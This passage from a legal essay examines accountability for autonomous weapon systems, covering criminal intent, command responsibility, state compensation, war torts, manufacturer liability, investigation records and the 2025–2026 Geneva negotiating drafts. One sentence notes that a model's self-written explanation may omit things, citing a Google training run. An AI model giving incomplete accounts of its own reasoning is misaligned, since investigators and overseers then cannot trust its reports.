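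The wider reading has a good purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the Elements of Crimes, and Bo concedes that it would not help in most cases. Working with machines changes what people know about the risks they take. A commander who has never seen a drone's error rate cannot consciously accept it, and one who has read a reassuring test report may believe the risk is negligible.

The legal scholar Neha Jain has proposed a standard of "opaque recklessness". It would cover a commander who knows that using an autonomous weapon carries a substantial and unjustified risk but does not know exactly what might go wrong. Suppose engineers warn a commander that a new version of a drone's software behaves strangely in snow, but the commander launches the drone in a snowstorm anyway and it attacks an ambulance. Under Jain's standard, it would be no defence that nobody had predicted such an attack.

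Amoroso objects that this comes close to guilt without fault and could turn the nearest human into a scapegoat. That danger is real if courts treat every AWS as an unjustified risk, but smaller if prosecutors must prove that the commander received a specific warning or ignored an obvious one. Amoroso's practical objection is harder to answer. The change would require reforming international criminal law, and states may be as reluctant to make their soldiers easier to convict as to ban the weapons.

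A large enough operation might meet even the strict test. If drones with a 5% error rate encounter 100 surrendering soldiers, the chance that they will attack at least one is about 99.4%. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the crime requires knowledge about the people killed, and that any long bombing campaign makes some mistaken deaths almost certain. Courts have not settled the question for AWS. According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted by 2025 for a war crime committed with such a weapon.

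### Programmers, commanders, supervisors and officials

Before a court considers anyone's state of mind, it has to decide who carried out the attack. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has argued that a robot performs an act in the criminal sense whenever it moves, even under remote control. Gaeta rejects this for weapons, arguing that the person who uses an AWS directs the attack even if the software selects the target or malfunctions. This is the better view, because a soldier whose missile goes off course still directs the attack. A person therefore always carries out an autonomous attack, though that person may not have a guilty mind.

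Programmers are unlikely to be tried for war crimes. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and Gaeta notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, before anyone knows in which war the weapon will be used. Bo has argued elsewhere that they can still be guilty, because they partly decide how the weapon will apply the law and their influence continues after activation. Her argument is strongest for engineers who update software during a war. If the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an engineer sends out a new target profile that afternoon, the link to the conflict is clear. The engineer would still need the required mens rea, and a careless error in the code would not be enough to establish it.

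The commander who launches the weapon is the most plausible defendant. A commander who uses an AWS to kill civilians is as guilty as one who uses a rifle. A court could also infer intent if a drone attacks every moving person and a commander sends it into a crowded market. Amoroso agrees that there is no responsibility gap when someone programs a weapon to commit crimes, or uses it outside its intended setting where it is likely to commit them. It is harder to hold commanders responsible when they take a moderate risk and hope no civilians are hit, because under the ICC's strict approach to intent they are probably not guilty of attacking civilians.

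A supervisor can be guilty only if the weapon has a human on the loop. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but targets a bus full of civilians. If a supervisor sees the bus and deliberately lets the attack continue, most people would call that as bad as ordering the attack.

It is legally unclear whether failing to stop an autonomous weapon from attacking civilians counts as committing the crime of attacking them. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) explains that the doctrine that treats a failure to act as committing a crime seems to cover only crimes defined by their results. The Rome Statute defines attacking civilians by conduct, so someone must direct an attack. Additional Protocol I requires that the attack cause death or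 serious injury, so a failure to stop it is easier to treat as the crime. Legal systems also differ on whether they accept the doctrine.

Bo nevertheless expects trials to focus more on failures to supervise as people hand over more targeting to machines. Such trials would be fair only if the supervisor had time to understand the situation and stop the attack. An operator who had half a second to notice the bus should not go to prison so that the army can say a human was responsible.

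Officials who approve weapons have more time to think. The US law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed that procurement managers, developers and legal advisers bear the main responsibility for war crimes involving an AWS, because only they can ensure that it is capable of complying with the law. Gaeta suggests that the duty to review new weapons might bind the individuals who carry out the review, so that a serious breach could be a crime, but she presents this as an idea that needs more work.

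Amoroso doubts that such officials would have a guilty mind, since even the designers may not understand why the weapon acts as it does. That is a good defence for an official who relied on honest tests, but not for one who hid a report showing that the drone attacks people with raised hands. An official who hid such a report deserves more blame than the commander who trusted the approval. The war crimes in the table still fit this conduct poorly, because hiding a report is not the same as directing an attack. An offence of deceiving a weapons review would fit much better, and a government could create one in its own law without waiting for a treaty.

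### Command responsibility for a machine

Command responsibility, a doctrine of international criminal law, does not require intent. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, which is why several writers hope to apply the doctrine to AWS. Schmitt, among others, has argued that it would cover a commander who should have known that an AWS was about to commit a war crime.

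Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it makes commanders answer for crimes by other people. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on secondary liability for international crimes, notes that the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and that a robot may be unable to commit one because it has no mens rea. If a drone kills a prisoner and no human is guilty, the death is not a crime that the commander failed to prevent. The duty to punish makes no sense for a machine either, because an army can repair or scrap a drone but cannot put it on trial.

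Amoroso adds two practical objections. The commander must at least have been able to foresee what the subordinate would do, which may be impossible with an unpredictable weapon. An AWS may also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Both objections are weaker after the first failure. If a drone attacks a surrendering soldier on Monday and the commander launches the same model on Tuesday without asking why, the commander could have foreseen the risk and had a day to act.

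Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias have proposed adapting the doctrine of command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons, which attack computer systems. Applied to a drone, the same approach would treat the weapon as a subordinate and ask whether the commander had effective control over it and should have known what it would do. These are the right questions, but Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "crimes", and judges would have to stretch both words to convict someone. Criminal courts should be reluctant to do that, because people are entitled to know in advance what is a crime. Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article on the subject is titled "A Weapon is No Subordinate". Akkus (2020), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems Under International Law*, also concludes that applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons is unworkable.

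It would be more honest for states to create a separate offence for commanders who launch or keep using an AWS when they should know that it is likely to attack protected people. This offence would not require pretending that the machine committed a crime, and its penalty could reflect negligence instead of murder. Command responsibility still applies when a human subordinate commits the crime, so a general who learns that a captain is using drones to hunt villagers and does nothing is responsible for the captain's crimes.

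### The limping man in court

Suppose the limping man raises both hands and the drone kills him. A soldier who saw his hands and shot him anyway would be guilty of killing a person hors de combat. The commander who launched the drone seventy minutes earlier did not know that the man would surrender, so he lacked the knowledge the crime requires. Proving recklessness might not be enough, because the corresponding crime in Additional Protocol I also requires the attacker to know that the victim was hors de combat.

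A soldier might not have seen the surrender either. If fog hid the man's hands, a soldier who shot him would have the same defence as the commander. The AWS therefore creates a new gap in criminal responsibility only where a soldier would have recognised the surrender and fired anyway. Criminal law matters most in those cases, but they could not be prosecuted in the same way because no soldier was there to recognise the surrender.

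The answer changes if the commander deliberately set the drone to kill people with their hands raised. A prosecutor could then argue that the commander intended to kill people who had surrendered and knew how the weapon would identify them. A charge of denying quarter would be harder to prove, because the Elements of Crimes refer to an order given to "subordinate forces", and a setting in a drone is not obviously such an order. That charge would be much easier to prove if the commander also told the drone crews that there should be no survivors.

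In the needless version, where a patrol could have captured the man, a soldier who shot him would almost certainly face no criminal charge. Even if Goodman is right and the man was hors de combat, the commander did not know he was defenceless. The drone makes little difference to criminal guilt here because the law was already permissive.

Killing the man as he limps home, when nobody could capture him, is merciless, but it has never been a war crime for a soldier. Orwell would have committed no crime if he had shot the half-dressed soldier. If an AWS kills in the same circumstances, there is no gap in criminal guilt, because there is no crime.

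Someone may still be to blame. If a commander could have limited the drone to armed men approaching friendly positions without any military disadvantage, but sent it after everyone with a rifle, the commander chose a harsher policy than necessary. People can criticise that choice even though no court can punish it.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

Human control during an attack does not guarantee a prosecution either. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The charity had given US forces the hospital's coordinates. People chose the target, watched it through the aircraft's sensors and fired the guns.

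The US military's investigation, released in April 2016, found a series of human errors and equipment failures. The crew was supposed to attack a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, and a data link failed during the flight. After the crew moved away to avoid a suspected missile, the coordinates they entered pointed the sensors at an open field. The crew then looked for a building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. The aircraft's system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.

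The investigation concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen people, including a general, received disciplinary or administrative measures such as reprimands, suspension and retraining, but none faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

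That explanation fits the strict reading of the Rome Statute, but under the approach in the Galić case, a prosecutor could at least have asked whether anyone had knowingly taken an unjustified risk. The dispute over recklessness matters for ordinary air strikes as well as for AWS. Bo notes that criminal cases about the conduct of hostilities are rare, partly because the law mainly addresses intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue the rest.

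More recently, according to Al Jazeera's *Can AI systems make moral decisions in war?*, the US military's Maven AI system helped to strike targets in Iran on 28 February 2026, including a primary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. Bloomberg traced the error to outdated satellite intelligence. Four months later, the Pentagon's investigation had stalled.

If an AWS had mistaken the Kunduz hospital for the Taliban-held building, the criminal result would probably have been the same, but discipline might have been different. Some of the sixteen made their errors during the flight and the attack, and an AWS with no human in or on the loop would have left fewer such people to reprimand. The army could still have disciplined whoever launched the weapon without the list of protected sites, because that failure occurred before the aircraft reached the city and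 the army would not have had to prove intent.

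## State responsibility, compensation and investigation

A state can owe compensation for a killing even if none of its soldiers has committed a crime. To establish that it does, the victims' side has to show that the state itself broke international law. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the United States offered $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each injury, but it called these condolence payments, which governments make out of sympathy without accepting that they owe anything.

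### Attributing the attack to the state

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under its articles, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The breach need not be intentional or careless unless the rule the state broke requires that. The responsible state must stop the breach and make full reparation, usually by paying for the losses.

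Attributing an autonomous weapon's attack to a state causes little difficulty. Armed forces are part of the state, so it is responsible for what they do even when they disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". This covers an attack by an autonomous drone because the soldiers who launch it are such persons, and the attack is their act even if the software has learned something nobody intended. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the group's 2022 report, in which states agreed that a wrongful act involving such weapons "entails international responsibility of that State".

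A court can hold a state responsible for its army's unlawful acts without first finding a soldier guilty. In 2005, the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for killings and other abuses by its army in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. Attribution is harder if a government gives drones to a militia, because the government is generally responsible for the militia's attacks only if it directed or controlled them.

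### Whether a machine's error is a breach

Proving a breach is harder, because IHL allows for honest mistakes. A soldier who destroys a farmer's truck after reasonably taking it for an army vehicle has probably not broken the rule of distinction, since lawyers judge attackers on the information they had at the time. If an autonomous drone misidentifies the truck, no person has formed a belief about it. The government could argue that the commander reasonably expected the drone's strikes to be lawful, and that the error was an accident, like a missile losing a fin.

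The international lawyers Abhimanyu George Jain and Magdalena Pacholska both examined this problem in 2023. Pacholska argues that it predates AI, because IHL has never made clear how an honest mistake affects a state's responsibility. In her view, the state remains responsible through the commander, who must deploy the weapon lawfully. She suggests that if a machine could change its own rules beyond limits set by people, it might be fairer to regard it as an agent of the state, whose conduct counts as the state's own.

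A court would still have to decide whether the machine's mistake was reasonable, and software makes mistakes that no person would. A workable test is what an attentive soldier would have recognised in the same images. If a soldier would have seen a farmer's truck, the state should not escape responsibility by having replaced the soldier with software. If a soldier would have made the same mistake, the victim is no worse off than under present law.

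Article 41 already comes close to this test, because an attacker violates it by failing to recognise a surrender that was clear in the circumstances. Suppose the limping man raises both hands in daylight, thirty metres from the drone's camera. The commander has committed no war crime, but there is a good argument that his state has violated Article 41. The state would reply that nobody was there to recognise the surrender. A court should be slow to accept this defence, since the state chose to send the weapon without anyone monitoring it.

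Victims can also challenge the preparations for an attack. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British soldiers' killing of three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The soldiers honestly believed that the suspects were about to set off a bomb, and the court did not fault them for firing. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. This reasoning suits a drone with no human in or on the loop, because people make all their decisions about it in advance, although planners have less control over a battlefield than over a security operation.

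In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele, Ethiopia, also dropped cluster bombs on a residential area and a school. The claims commission that the two countries set up after the war did not find that Eritrea had aimed at civilians, but held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. In 2025, the European Court of Human Rights similarly found Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Whoever fired it had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. The court did not need to identify them, and it objected to the lack of any measures to verify the target.

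A state that launches an untested drone has a weak defence against a claim for compensation. But a state that measured the drone's error rate, chose the least harmful weapon available and set sensible limits may owe nothing, even if the drone kills a family by mistake.

### Claims based on humanity alone

A state is responsible only if it has broken an obligation. On the middle reading of the Martens Clause, the principle of humanity is not a separate obligation, but judges could rely on it to find that "feasible" precautions include a camera that can detect raised hands at night.

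That would not always help the limping man's family. If a patrol could have captured him, their claim depends on whether the court accepts a duty to capture. If the drone kills him as he limps home, they have no claim under IHL, however merciless the attack.

Human rights law forbids arbitrary killing in general terms, but the International Court of Justice held in its nuclear weapons opinion that, in war, IHL determines which killings are arbitrary. A court that follows this approach will seldom find that an attack permitted by IHL violates human rights law.

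### Courts open to victims

Even a strong claim may have no court to hear it. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A bereaved family therefore depends on its government, which may have other priorities or may itself have launched the drone. Courts in the family's own country usually cannot hear a claim against a foreign state either. In 2012, in a case between Germany and Italy, the Court held that states are immune from foreign courts for what their armed forces do during an armed conflict.

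The remaining option for victims is to sue in the courts of the attacking state. US law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. German courts rejected claims over a NATO attack on a bridge at Varvarin, in Serbia, and over the 2009 bombing of two fuel tankers near Kunduz, which a German colonel had ordered. But in 2022 a court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a residential compound near Chora, in Afghanistan, in 2007, because the Dutch government had not adequately explained why it considered the compound a military target. A state that could not explain why its autonomous drone had attacked a house might lose for the same reason.

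Relatives of the three people killed at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia may also be able to claim compensation from Russia. Since 2023, a register set up through the Council of Europe has recorded damage from Russia's wrongful acts in Ukraine, and in December 2025 more than 30 states signed a convention to create a commission that would decide the claims. Because the invasion itself was unlawful, the relatives may not have to prove that the strike broke IHL or that a machine chose the target. But Russia has joined neither arrangement, so collecting the money may be much harder than establishing that Russia owes it.

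### War torts

In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a broader remedy, which she called "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which a victim can claim damages without anyone being convicted of a crime. Under her proposal, a state would pay for serious violations of IHL by its AWS, and victims would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm or was careless. In 2022, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks.

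States have already accepted liability without fault for space objects. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches one must pay for any damage the object does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. But states would expect liability for war torts to cost them far more, because weapons are designed to do damage and satellites rarely hurt anyone.

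The main practical argument for war torts is that they would give armies a financial reason to prevent mistakes. Suppose compensation is $200,000 per death, and families can prove fault in only one case in 20. A software improvement that prevents 20 deaths would then save the army about $200,000. If the army had to pay for every death, the same improvement would save $4 million.

Armies may not respond to these costs the way companies do, because taxpayers provide the money. A rich government might even treat compensation as the price of careless bombing and stop looking for the people who made the mistakes. The 2016 version could also push armies towards worse weapons. If payment were automatic only for autonomous weapons, an army could save money by using artillery that would kill 30 civilians instead of autonomous drones that would kill 20. The 2022 version avoids this by covering every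 weapon, but governments would be even less likely to accept it.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent as an open legal question. They use "AI agent" broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. They argue that strict liability would impede the use of agents unless deployers could manage and insure the risk. This is a serious objection for civilian software, but deterring some uses of a weapon that attacks people might be a benefit.

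### Suing the manufacturer

Victims could instead sue the company that built the weapon, but in the United States two doctrines can stop them. The first comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after failing to escape from a crashed helicopter. The Supreme Court protected military suppliers from claims about a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

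These conditions are hard to apply to machine learning. A government may specify how often a drone must recognise a tank, but nobody specifies the internal numbers that make the drone mistake a truck for a tank. A victim could argue that the government never approved the defect, but the company would reply that the government had tested and accepted the finished model.

The second doctrine protects suppliers whose products the armed forces use in combat. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the highly automated Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Relatives sued the US government and companies that helped make Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992. It reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of care to people the armed forces fire on,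 even by mistake. The United States paid the families $61.8 million under a 1996 settlement with Iran, without accepting legal responsibility.

It is reasonable to protect a company from lawsuits when it built what the military insisted on. But if the government is immune too, the victims have nobody to sue. The protection is also much harder to justify when the company knew of a fault in its software and hid it.

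European law may be more favourable. The EU's new product liability directive covers software sold after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that courts assessing whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. Courts have not yet tested whether someone injured in a war zone could use this law against a weapons company.

Other lawsuits concern suppliers further from the battlefield. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas over chips found in Russian weapons, alleging that the companies had done too little to keep the chips out of Russia. In November 2026, according to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI for allegedly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Neither case will determine what the designer of a targeting model owes the people the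 model misidentifies.

### What investigators need

After an ordinary strike, investigators can ask the crew why they fired, though the answers may be wrong. Members of the Vincennes crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. After an attack by an autonomous weapon with no human in or on the loop, investigators can only examine the recordings and question the people who prepared the weapon.

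To investigate the limping man's death, investigators would need the drone's video and position, the commander's settings, the exact version of the model, the scores it produced and the score that triggered the attack. Test results and the history of software updates would help show what the army knew about the risk.

Investigators could rerun the decision with the original images and the same version of the model. They could then change one detail at a time, for example by blanking out the dropped rifle, and see whether the drone would still have attacked. They could also run the model on 1,000 similar surrenders. If it attacked in 50 of them, the death was not a freak accident, and better testing would probably have revealed the danger.

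Such a rerun is stronger evidence than an explanation written by the model, which may leave things out, as happened in Google's training run. A rerun can show that the rifle triggered the attack, but lawyers must still decide whether the attack was lawful.

A drone can store two hours of video on a cheap memory card, since at 5 megabits per second the video takes up only 4.5 gigabytes. But many attack drones destroy themselves when they strike, and a drone built to work under jamming may have no radio link to send its records before impact. Armies can also encrypt data so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot read it, though the Russians had not encrypted the data on the Zaporizhzhia drone.

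Any surviving records usually belong to the state that launched the weapon. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference when another state had exclusive control of the place where the evidence lay. Judges could apply the same reasoning to a government that deletes its logs or refuses to disclose them. Blycha and colleagues would instead register every AI system in advance to an identified person or organisation, because they doubt that courts could otherwise trace the evidence to whoever should be liable. A register would identify who was responsible for an AWS, but investigators would still need the logs to find out what went wrong.

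### The Patriot shootdowns

Inquiries into the US Patriot air-defence system show how much investigators can learn when a highly automated weapon hits the wrong target. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

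The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, which reported in 2004, explained most of what had happened. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado matched them. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had an incomplete picture of the airspace. The board thought that if they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

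The board was less certain why the Tornado had not answered the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. It considered a power failure the most likely explanation but could not prove it.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the loss of the F/A-18. A false missile track appeared on the Patriot crews' screens, and an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to readiness. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to fire.

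The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It had too little data to determine the exact causes of the shootdowns, but it identified failings in the system. Equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had worked badly, as it had in earlier exercises. Units had shared too little information, and operators had relied too heavily on automation. These findings justified changes to the weapon and to training, though they might not have been enough to blame a particular person.

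Investigators of an attack by an AWS would often have less evidence than the Patriot inquiries had. The Patriot crews survived and could describe their decisions, and firing a missile did not destroy the battery's computer. The British board could also examine the classification criteria and see that they were too broad, whereas a learned model contains no list of criteria to examine. The inquiries also did not have to decide whether a mistaken attack breached IHL, because the rule of distinction protects civilians, not allied military aircraft.

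### Accountability in the Geneva text

A treaty could require states to investigate and to keep the necessary records. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft included five clauses on accountability. States and individuals would remain responsible and accountable for their decisions, because neither can be transferred to machines. States would also have to ensure individual accountability, prevent and suppress violations, and have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" after possible breaches of IHL. A further clause recommended training, guidance and understandable controls.

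Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the clause on machines but argued that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This argument is persuasive for personal blame, but a state can owe compensation even for a strike that no human controlled.

The December draft did not require weapons to be traceable or explainable, but the July 2026 draft did, and the ICRC listed this among the requirements that states had to keep. Britain told delegates that traceability generally means the ability to reconstruct how a system was developed, what data it used and how it reached its outputs, according to the United Nations transcript. Utrecht University made the most practical suggestion at the same session, because it named something an investigator could ask for. The university proposed adding that states should retain "records such as operational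 logs" so that they could review how a weapon had functioned.

By 3 September, the chair had dropped explainability from the text. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan could not see how anyone could ensure accountability without traceability. Israel said it was unclear what standard the word "traceability" set, and Israel and the United States wanted to delete the paragraph.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Draft of 3 September 2026 | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
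|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Stays with states, parties to the conflict and individuals | Substantially the same | Includes measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the chair |
| Incidents | Mechanisms for "investigation, reporting and appropriate action" | "Effective internal mechanisms", without those words | The chair's summary does not mention investigations |
| Traceability | No requirement | Required | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |
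| Explainability | No requirement | Dropped after appearing in the July draft | Removed, according to Human Rights Watch |

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said the clause on incidents had been reduced to its essence, without "interfering in internal matters". Britain pointed out that the clause no longer made clear what the mechanisms it mentioned were for. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it did not think the clause reflected an existing legal duty, and Russia preferred "are encouraged to". Ukraine had argued the day before that customary law already required effective mechanisms of investigation.

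Turkey also asked that the duty to prevent and suppress violations apply only within a state's own territory. That would remove much of the duty's value, since armies often use these weapons abroad. The chair's later summary, in the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory session, refers only to "measures related to responsibility and accountability", so it does not show how these disputes ended.

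Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. If other governments take the same view, a state whose civilians have died could receive a drone's logs and still be unable to rerun the decision that led to their deaths.
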